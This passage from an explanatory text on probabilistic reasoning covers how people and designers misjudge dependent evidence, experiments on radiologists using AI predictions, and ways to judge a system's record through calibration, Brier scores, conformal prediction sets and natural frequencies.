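She may also expect connections that the network correctly leaves out. In the lung-cancer network, once we know that a patient has cancer, his shortness of breath doesn't change what we should expect from his X-ray. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* found that people in comparable problems still judged one effect more probable when the other was present. It attributes this to people imagining only a few cases, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists this as one of three known errors in causal reasoning, along with failing to explain away and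 drawing conclusions that are too cautious.

### Evidence that fits two rivals

The fever fits an infection and a drug reaction equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them, but it raised the probability of each from 10% to 53%. In *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2018) named the mistake of dismissing such evidence as worthless. People who make it assume that evidence can support one hypothesis only at the other's expense.

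The assumption is correct if exactly one of the two hypotheses must be true. If we know that one of two brothers broke a window, a fingerprint that is equally probable whichever of them did it doesn't change the probability that either is guilty. Usually, though, there is a third possibility. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease A, a 10% chance of disease B and an 80% chance of neither, and can't have both. A rash appears in 80% of people with either disease and 10% of everyone else. If the patient has the rash, the three possibilities become equally likely, so the probabilities of A and B each rise from 10% to 33%.

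Readers can avoid the mistake by comparing each hypothesis with its own negation instead of with its main rival. For disease A, this means comparing people who have A with everyone who doesn't. Most people without A are healthy, so only about 18% of them have the rash, and the likelihood ratio is 4.5.

### How designers make the same mistakes

Designers have good reason to assume independence, because every arrow they leave out of a network means fewer numbers to estimate. A naive Bayes model goes furthest by treating all findings as independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true.

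Suppose such a program uses fever, chills and sweating as evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, and the three nearly always occur together. Starting from a probability of 1%, the program multiplies the odds by 125 and reports 56%. If chills and sweating add no information beyond the fever, the answer should be 4.8%. The designer has made the same mistake as the students who averaged the overlapping reports, and the program will repeat it for every patient.

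Designers can also mishandle rival causes. A program that estimates the risk of infection without asking about drugs will give 53% to every feverish patient, including those whose fever is explained by a drug. Early programs that assumed each patient had exactly one disease made the opposite mistake. In the fever example, such a program would lower the probability of infection to 0% once someone confirmed the drug reaction, even though one in ten such patients has both. A program that lists only diseases A and B will start them at 50% each and leave them there after the rash is added as evidence. It makes the zero-sum error because its designer left out the possibility that the patient has neither disease.

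A lay person can expose many of these faults without seeing the program's tables.

| What to ask | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|
| Do two findings come from the same sample, device or record? | One piece of evidence counted twice |
| Had one expert seen the other's conclusion, or did they have the same training? | Agreement worth less than it seems |
| Could something other than this diagnosis produce both findings? | A missing link between them |
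| What else could explain the finding, and does the program ask about it? | A cause that can't be explained away |
| Can two of the listed diseases occur together, and can the patient have none of them? | Hypotheses wrongly treated as the only rivals |

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, warn that shared evidence, direct contact and a shared background can all make reports agree, so agreement alone doesn't show which of them caused it. They note that lay people tend to miss the redundancy in shared evidence but seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. People therefore most need to be reminded of the question about samples and records.

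The user can also experiment by entering the positive test alone, the abnormal scan alone, and then both. If the clinic's program reports 7.5%, 4.8% and 29%, the scan has multiplied the odds by 5 both with and without the test, so the program is treating the two results as independent. If she knows that cysts can cause false alarms on both, she can tell that 29% is too high, even if she can't say whether it should be 14% or 20%.

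The lung-cancer network fails a check of this kind. Shortness of breath multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.2 whether or not the X-ray is positive. But pneumonia can cause both breathlessness and an abnormal X-ray, and the network doesn't include it, so its 10.3% probability of cancer for a patient with both findings is probably too high. If the network included pneumonia, a doctor could test for explaining away by entering it as a known diagnosis and seeing whether the probability of cancer falls.

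## Combining the system's probability with one's own knowledge

A program's probability and a doctor's own opinion usually rest on some of the same evidence, because both come from examining the same patient. She should therefore adjust the program's probability only for what she knows and the program doesn't take into account.

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, so the prior odds are 1:9. She sees signs on a patient's scan with a likelihood ratio of 4, which puts the probability at 31%. A program then gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 6. If her reading and the program's are independent, the odds become 1:9 × 4 × 6, or 24:9, a probability of 73%.

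But if the program analysed the same scan, it probably picked up many of the signs she saw. Suppose that, among patients whose scans look like this to her, the program's result is only 1.5 times as probable in those with the disease as in those without it. The odds are then 1:9 × 4 × 1.5, or 6:9, and the probability is 40%. The program alone would also have given 40%, since 1:9 × 6 is 6:9. Her reading adds nothing in this example, so she should accept the program's figure.

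She does have something to add if the patient has been coughing for weeks and nobody told the program. If the cough has a likelihood ratio of 3, whatever the scan shows, she should multiply the program's odds of 6:9 by 3, which gives 18:9, or 67%. In general:

final odds = system's odds × likelihood ratio of what the system didn't use

If the program has a field for coughs, entering the cough there is easier and safer. A Bayesian network will then do the multiplication and allow for any overlap its builder included.

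Averaging the doctor's 31% and the program's 40% gives about 35%, which is too low whether or not the readings overlap. Multiplying the doctor's odds of 4:9 by the program's 6:9 is worse. It gives 23%, less than either figure, because both already include the low base rate and multiplying counts it twice.

Combining a program's probability with one's own knowledge is often easier for patients than for doctors. A patient's knowledge of her symptoms and family history seldom overlaps with what a program finds in an image, so she mainly has to ask which of those facts somebody has already entered. A doctor has to judge how far her own impression rests on the same evidence as the program's result, and she can't inspect how either was formed.

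### The experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists combine an AI program's predictions with their own knowledge. They hired 194 of their 227 radiologists through teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. The other 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Sometimes they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both.

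The program, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several findings. A user has to combine its probability with her own knowledge, as she would with a Bayesian expert system, although CheXpert isn't one. The radiologists learned how accurate the program was and that it used only the X-ray. They studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start.

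The researchers used three designs, because each had a weakness that another could make up for.

| Radiologists | What they did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read each patient once, under one of the four conditions | No comparison of the same reading with and without AI |
| 33 | Read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | They might remember a patient |
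| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look might help by itself |

For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was. The slider had six ranges, labelled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference to the results.

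Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could share a mistake. The main results held under several other standards, including one limited to cases on which the panel was clear.

The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The program was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. If we pick one patient with a finding and one without, the program gives the first a higher probability 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would raise this to 88%.

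Using the program's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the program's, but on average their estimates were no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. They evidently had useful knowledge that the program lacked, but they couldn't combine it with the program's output.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the predictions helped radiologists when the program gave a finding a probability near zero, but harmed them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and understood the program would never do worse on average after seeing its output, because she could always ignore it.

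### Two errors at once

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that the economist David Grether had developed for studying such errors:

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

Bayes' rule requires b and d both to be 1, and a likelihood ratio that allows for what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting version had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, and its likelihood ratios made no such allowance. The radiologists therefore gave the program far too little weight compared with their own opinion, and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

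These errors can partly cancel. With a b of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 6 counts as only 1.6. In the example that opened this section, a doctor with the radiologists' average weights would estimate 44%, close to the correct 40%. Correcting only one error could make her estimate less accurate. If training persuaded her to give the program full weight but she still ignored the overlap, she would estimate 73%.

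Underweighting can't explain the harm, because a person who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still ends up better informed. Ignoring the overlap can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. All 100 have a shadow on their scan, and so do 100 healthy patients, so a doctor who sees a shadow puts the probability of illness at 50%. A program can partly tell the two kinds of shadow apart. Among patients with shadows, it reports 80% for 80 of the ill and 20 of the healthy, and 20% for the other 20 ill and 80 healthy. It reports 0% for everyone without a shadow.

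If the program reports 20%, a doctor who has seen the shadow should lower her probability of illness from 50% to 20%, because for her the report is evidence that the shadow is harmless. The report looks like evidence of illness because 20% is twice the base rate. If she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the program's, she will multiply her even odds by 2.25 and raise her probability to 69%. If she also gives the program as little weight as the radiologists did, she will still raise it, to 55%.

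The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the program's probability was between 20 and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of assessments the prediction seemed to be a reason to raise the estimate but was a reason to lower it given what the radiologist already knew, or the reverse. In these assessments, seeing the prediction increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, where ignoring the overlap should do no harm, seeing it reduced the error by 9.5 points.

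This explanation is less certain than the finding that the predictions didn't help. The researchers hadn't registered the statistical model in advance, and they compared only a few versions of it. Radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48% did better with the program than without it.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used 15 findings from the same data to examine which radiologists benefited from the program. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the program and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since someone who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the program. But the link with confidence was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, and it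 doesn't show that teaching people to judge their own accuracy would help.

### Advice that agrees and advice that contradicts

Many programs give only a verdict, without the probability that the radiologists saw. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how 377 American adults respond to such verdicts. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and judged how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

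People's answers were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it. The assistant was right 76.3% of the time, so nearly everyone would have done better by copying its answers. How much people changed their answers depended on what they had thought before.

| Belief before the advice | Advice | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% sure the person was over 21 | Over 21 | Less than 1 point |
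| Just under 50% | Over 21 | About 8 points up |
| At most 10% | Over 21 | About 29 points up |

The assistant said "Over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. People who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21 raised their average probability that the person was over 21 from 2.5% to 31.8%, as if the ratio were 18. A change from 45% to 53% corresponds to a ratio of only 1.4. Judged by the assistant's error rates, the advice therefore had too much influence on people with firm opinions and too little on people with weak ones. The large changes may still have been sensible, because many of the firm opinions were wrong.

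The assistant's agreement had almost no effect on people's answers, and on average it had none on those who already put the probability above 62%. If the assistant's advice had been independent of their own impression, someone at 70% should have gone up to 87%. Staying at 70% would be right only if the advice added no information. It probably did add some, because the assistant was much better than they were at judging ages, even though it used the same photograph.

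Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule described these answers better than the formula used for the radiologists. Under that rule, people keep a belief that already fits the advice, and otherwise move part of the way towards one that does. That explains why the largest changes came from people who had been most certain of the opposite. It also suggests that a verdict without a probability encourages people to ignore confirmation, since "more likely over 21" is true whether the probability is 51% or 99%.

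Half the participants had learned the assistant's accuracy and its error rates for each age group, and they saw the error rates again with every recommendation. They updated in much the same way as the other participants, so showing people the right likelihood ratio evidently doesn't lead them to use it.

People can also learn from experience how accurate a program is, but they learn slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 Americans a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds of a task, participants saw whether it had been right. Their estimates of its accuracy changed about half as much as Bayes' rule required, and these estimates were the main influence on whether they let it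 answer for them.

Participants also carried their opinion of the assistant over to the next task. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable when the assistant is the same, but here it was misleading. A nurse who has seen a program do well with X-rays could make the same mistake by assuming it will do as well with blood tests.

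### When is following the program a mistake?

In other experiments, doctors seem to rely on AI too much. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the program had wrongly marked the mammogram as clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. When the program's output leads a doctor to stop searching early, she has less knowledge of her own to combine with it.

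AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which forming an opinion before seeing the program's advice gave radiologists little protection against its errors. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the program's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to the program's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Deciding first does leave a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

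The Radiological Society of North America describes a study with an even larger gap. Doctors' diagnoses were right 85 to 93% of the time when the AI's advice was right and 24 to 26% when it was wrong, depending on the kind of explanation the AI gave. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the same doctors would have done on those cases unaided.

A person can reason correctly and still follow wrong advice. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a patient is healthy, and an independent program that is right nine times in ten, for ill and healthy patients alike, reports that he is ill. The odds of illness rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79%, so she should accept the program's conclusion. She will be wrong in about one such case in five, and researchers who counted only those cases would conclude that she relies too much on the program. Radiologists who don't know that someone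 has tampered with the advice are in a similar position.

A person who changes her answer by the same moderate amount however good the advice is will seem stubborn in a study of good advice and gullible in a study of bad advice. To tell whether she gives the program the right weight, researchers have to compare her answers with those that the program's accuracy and her own knowledge justify, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

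Records from ordinary practice rarely allow this comparison. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists using an AI tool for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 97.2% of its negative results and 84.1% of its positive ones, so they rejected about one positive result in six. That could be healthy scepticism or neglect, depending on how many of the rejected results were correct.

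### Do people and programs do better together?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI programs to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI on its own, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

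The same researchers had found the same pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The faces experiment shows how both can be true, since the assistant made people more accurate but would have been more accurate still by itself.

The two reviews make different comparisons, so their findings about who benefits need not conflict. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the earlier one found that combinations worked better when the humans were more accurate than the AI. The new one finds larger gains over unaided people when the AI was stronger. A weak judge can improve a lot by copying a strong program and still be less accurate than the program. A strong judge has less to gain from a weak program, but may use it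 to become more accurate than either would be alone.

We can learn little about any particular system from these averages, because results varied widely between experiments. The 2024 figures are probably the better guide to expert systems, since the new review excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. The AI programs that did the reviewing may also have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes the pattern they both found more convincing.

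### Giving each case to one reader

If people are bad at combining the system's probability with their own knowledge, one solution is not to have them combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the program's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the program should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the prediction.

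Agarwal and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023, and in the August 2026 version they still conclude that cases should usually go to either the radiologist or the program alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the program's help. Both versions include the condition "unless these mistakes can be corrected". If radiologists combined the information properly, they should see the predictions in many more cases.

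Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, and the physician Eric Topol turned this idea into a proposal for hospitals, which RSNA (2025) announced in July. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide the work. The program can prepare the background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can make the diagnosis and the program can write the report. Or the hospital can sort the cases so that the program clears normal scans alone, radiologists read others alone, and both work on the rest.

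The new meta-analysis gives this some support, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But that is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test the arrangements in pilot programmes, and they think no single agency can handle clinical certification of such systems.

Sorting cases works only if the hospital sets the threshold well. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) examined programs that clear some mammograms without a radiologist. In one set of mammograms, the program was more accurate than the radiologists. When it cleared 80% of the healthy women, the program and radiologists together could find more cancers than either alone for the same number of false alarms. When it cleared only 20% or 40% of them, the combination generally did worse than the program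 alone. In another set, the program was less accurate than the radiologists, and only the most cautious setting made both positive and negative results more reliable. A hospital therefore has to know whether the program or its radiologists are more accurate on its own patients before it can divide the work between them.

Separation also loses information, because a program that decides alone from an X-ray can't use the clinical history, which helped the radiologists most. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues for teaching people to combine the sources better. The paper re-analysed the 2024 data and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when people received explanations from the AI and learned afterwards whether they had been right. Few studies had tested this, so the paper calls for experiments designed to do so.

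A radiologist who never sees the program's probability still has to consider how the program selects the patients whose scans she reads. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the program clears 500 patients, of whom 5 are ill. Of the 500 it passes on, 95 are ill, so the base rate rises from 10% to 19%. If the radiologist sees a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 and still uses the old base rate, she will put the probability of illness at 31%. The new base rate would make it 48%, but that may be too high, since the program may have passed the scan on because of the same sign.

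## Judging the system by its record

A hospital that wants to know whether its program or its radiologists are more accurate has to compare their past answers with what turned out to be true. A lay person can make this comparison without understanding how the program reasons, as long as the system's owner has kept a record. She can start by checking whether the program is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the conclusions it gave a 70% probability turned out to be true, and likewise for its other probabilities.

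### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose a program at the clinic ignored the test and gave everyone a 1% chance of having the condition. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of these people have it, but useless for telling who they are. A good program must also give higher probabilities to ill people than to healthy ones.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. A reported 60% chance of illness scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the patient is ill and 0.6², or 0.36, if he is healthy.

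Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill. Program A gives every patient a 30% chance of being ill. Program B gives 40 patients a 60% chance, and 24 of them are ill. It gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them are ill. Program C gives the same 40 patients a 90% chance and everyone else 0%.

| Program | Calibrated? | Separates ill from healthy? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 0.21 |
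| B | Yes | Partly | 0.15 |
| C | No | Partly | 0.19 |

C is badly calibrated but still scores better than A. A user can use C's record to correct it, because reading its 90% as 60% and its 0% as 10% gives exactly B's probabilities, but no similar correction would improve A.

A Brier score means little on its own because it depends on how common the condition is. At the clinic, a program that gives every patient a 1% probability scores 0.0099, and one that uses the test result scores 0.0094. Both scores look far better than B's 0.15, and they differ by only 0.0005 even though the first program is useless. Comparing scores is fair only when they are for the same patients, and the first comparison should be with a program that always reports the base rate.

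### How many cases make a record

Suppose a program has rated 20 cases at 70%, and 11 of them, or 55%, came true. Whether this is bad luck or bad calibration depends on the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a percentage:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ number of cases)

For 20 cases, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. A shortfall of 15 points is only one and a half times as large, and a perfectly calibrated program would do this badly or worse about one time in nine. If the same shortfall occurred over 100 cases, with 55 coming true, the standard error would be under 5 points, and a perfectly calibrated program would do this badly or worse only about once in a thousand times.

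Those 100 cases check only one of the program's probabilities, and checking predictions of rare outcomes takes many more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, concluded that checking a medical prediction model takes at least 100 patients who had the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. With a base rate of 1%, the clinic would have to follow 10,000 people to find 100 who were ill. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a preference for more than 250 patients with the outcome and 250 without, which would take about 25,000 people.

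Smaller checks can easily mislead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 checks of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. Each check used 100 imaginary patients, about 43 of whom got worse. The simulation drew their outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was calibrated by construction, but someone who saw only one check could have concluded that it wasn't. A doctor who judges a program by the last 20 patients she remembers has much less evidence.

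How the cases were chosen matters as much as how many there are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used ten visual puzzles for each kind of AI help in an experiment, picked so that the AI was right on exactly six. This made the kinds of help easier to compare, but the probabilities shown to some participants may no longer have matched how often the AI was right. A company can create the same mismatch by leaving awkward cases out of its published record.

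### Do users notice when stated confidence is wrong?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Everyone did ten practice tasks, judged whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then did 30 more tasks.

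In the first experiment, 126 people practised without learning the right answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, less than the third expected from guessing among the three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, another 126 people learned after each practice task whether the AI had been right, and the researchers also told them whether it was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This time 76% recognised underconfidence and 74% recognised overconfidence. They can't have learned much from the ten outcomes, since an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. Most were probably repeating what the researchers had told them, and about a quarter still failed to recognise the miscalibration. The experiment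 therefore doesn't show whether people can spot miscalibration from feedback alone.

Knowing about the problem didn't help them use the advice.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (right) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
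| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people relied on the stated confidence, so they followed the overconfident AI too readily and rejected good advice from the underconfident one. Once they knew the confidence was too high, they followed less of the bad advice but also less of the good. They now distrusted the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. A warning might work better if it included the correction, such as "when this program reports 80%, it is right about 70% of the time".

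Even error rates in this form may not be enough. Kovach and colleagues displayed such rates in the age-guessing experiment, with little effect. When the assistant answered "over 21", for example, participants read that the person was over 21 "73% of the time".

### Language models that sound sure

A language model usually answers in prose, and readers have to judge from the wording how far to trust it. But the model also calculates a probability for each possible next word, which researchers can use to see how strongly it favoured its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal probability with readers' confidence in the answers. Across their experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, mostly with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

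Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities favoured the right one 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who had read the models' usual explanations favoured it 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-3.5, participants who thought they knew the subject were no better calibrated than those who didn't, and both groups had an error of about 29 percentage points.

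The study's design may partly explain the overestimate. The researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. A reader who expected the models' usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. They told the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give long reasons, short reasons or none. Readers responded sensibly to the expressions of doubt. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people were reading superficially and taking length as a sign of quality.

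When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a specialist.

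These models are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But the preference for long explanations comes from the readers, and it could also affect how they judge a Bayesian expert system that printed a page of reasons next to its probability.

### A short list instead of a probability

Some systems give a prediction set, which is a list of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. The usual method for building these lists, conformal prediction, relies directly on the system's record. Suppose a hospital takes 99 past patients whose disease it knows and looks up the probability its program gave to each patient's true disease. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 15%. For each new patient, it then lists every disease to which the program gives at least 15%. If the program gives a patient 60% for influenza, 25% for a cold and 10%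 for dengue, the list is "influenza, cold".

On average, at least 90% of such lists will contain the right disease if the new patients resemble the earlier ones. This is true even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated. The lists are longer when those probabilities don't clearly favor a few diseases.

The 90% guarantee is an average over many lists and doesn't apply to the one in hand, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Such guarantees are easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, says that if the list is B and D at a 95% confidence level, the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability". Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients get a list with one disease, and it is the right one for 882 of them. The other 100 get longer lists, and 68 of those contain the right disease. Overall, 95% of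 the lists contain the right disease, but for a patient with a longer list the chance is only 68%.

The guarantee also holds on average for any number of past patients, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. The hospital could promise 90% with either 19 or 99 past patients, but its actual rate would typically differ from 90% by 6 or 7 points with 19 patients and by 3 points with 99.

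Lists of likely answers seem to help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked each of 450 people to identify either objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some got no help, some got the program's three most likely answers, and some got conformal lists, which contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three but were shorter on average. People with conformal lists were the most accurate in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people given three answers, though the program's first choice was right 67% of the time.

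People also chose from the conformal lists about as often as the lists contained the right answer, for example 92% of the time for emotions. Someone who rejected 8% of the lists at random would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that people knew when to trust a list.

Unlike that trial, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared lists with a single probability. In the study, 599 people had to choose the right label for a picture from 1,000 possibilities. They were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the program's best answer and its probability, and 66% with a conformal list. The list's advantage was larger for some difficult pictures that the researchers had distorted in ways the program wasn't prepared for. On these, people were right 45% of the time with a list, 17% with a single answer, and 24% without help. But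 a list can be too long to be useful. On difficult undistorted pictures, accuracy was 74% with lists of about 8 labels and 53% with lists of about 51, although the pictures that produced the longer lists may also have been harder for people.

When a medical program gives a list of possible answers, its record should include the length of the list as well as how often the list contains the right answer, because a list of every possible answer would always contain it. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a cancer program's first choice was wrong, its list still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared a program's lists with the answers that several experts had given for the same images of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

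Lists may also help more with some people's cases than with others'. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found unequal benefits in two of three tasks. Lists built to contain the right answer equally often for every group even lowered participants' accuracy on some groups for which the program was less accurate.

Some designers avoid the question of trust by making the user choose from the program's list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that good results then don't depend on users' sense of when to rely on the list. But a doctor who knows the right diagnosis can't give it if the program has left it out.

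### When the record can't settle the question

A spotless record is weaker evidence about rare errors than it seems. A program with no serious errors in 100 cases could still make them 3% of the time, and it takes about 300 cases without one to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested claims about severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. None of the datasets contained enough severe cases to show that the error rate was 1% or lower, even if the program had made no errors.

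A record also applies only to people like those it covers, and a change in the base rate is enough to make it misleading. Even for the people it covers, the record is often incomplete. If the clinic follows up only people who test positive, it can check its 7.5% figure but won't find out about the 2 ill people among the 893 who test negative. Treatment can also hide what would have happened without it. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of getting worse and the nurses prevent it, a useful warning is recorded as a wrong prediction. And where doctors have no definitive test, as with many chest conditions, the record shows only how often the program agreed with experts.

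Criminal trials have most of these problems at once. Nobody reveals afterwards whether the defendant was really guilty, and a conviction can't confirm the program's figure if the jury relied on that figure to convict. The mix of evidence also differs so much between trials that there may be no group of similar cases to count.

A laboratory can still test a DNA program on samples from known people. If the program's likelihood ratios are right, at most one in a million people who didn't contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1 million or more. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 such people and none gets a ratio that high. A juror can conclude that the rate of such errors is probably below 3 in 1,000, but not that it is as low as 1 in a million.

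## Choosing how to show the numbers

The people who build and run an expert system can make it easier or harder to check by how they show its numbers. Suppose the clinic wants to explain the woman's 7.5%. It could print the three percentages behind it (1%, 80% and 10%) and leave her to work out how they combine. Or it could describe what happens to 1,000 people who come for testing. Ten of them have the condition, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the condition.

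Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They all come from one imagined population, divided first into ill and healthy people and then by test result. A doctor who kept a tally of her patients would get the same kind of numbers.

### What the counts save the reader

A reader who starts from the percentages needs five steps to reach the answer.

1. Multiply 1% by 80% to find the share of people who are ill and test positive, 0.8%.
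2. Subtract 1% from 100% to find the share who are healthy, 99%.
3. Multiply 99% by 10% to find the share who are healthy and test positive, 9.9%.
4. Add 0.8% and 9.9% to find the share who test positive, 10.7%.
5. Divide 0.8% by 10.7%, which gives 7.5%.

A reader who starts from the counts only has to add 8 and 99, and can stop at "8 of 107" without dividing. Whoever prepared the counts has already done the first three steps.

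The base rate is built into the 8 and the 99, so a reader who never thinks about it will still get the right answer. This helps with calculating the answer but can mislead someone who is checking it, because "8 of 107" alone doesn't show which base rate the clinic used. The clinic should therefore also print the 10 in 1,000.

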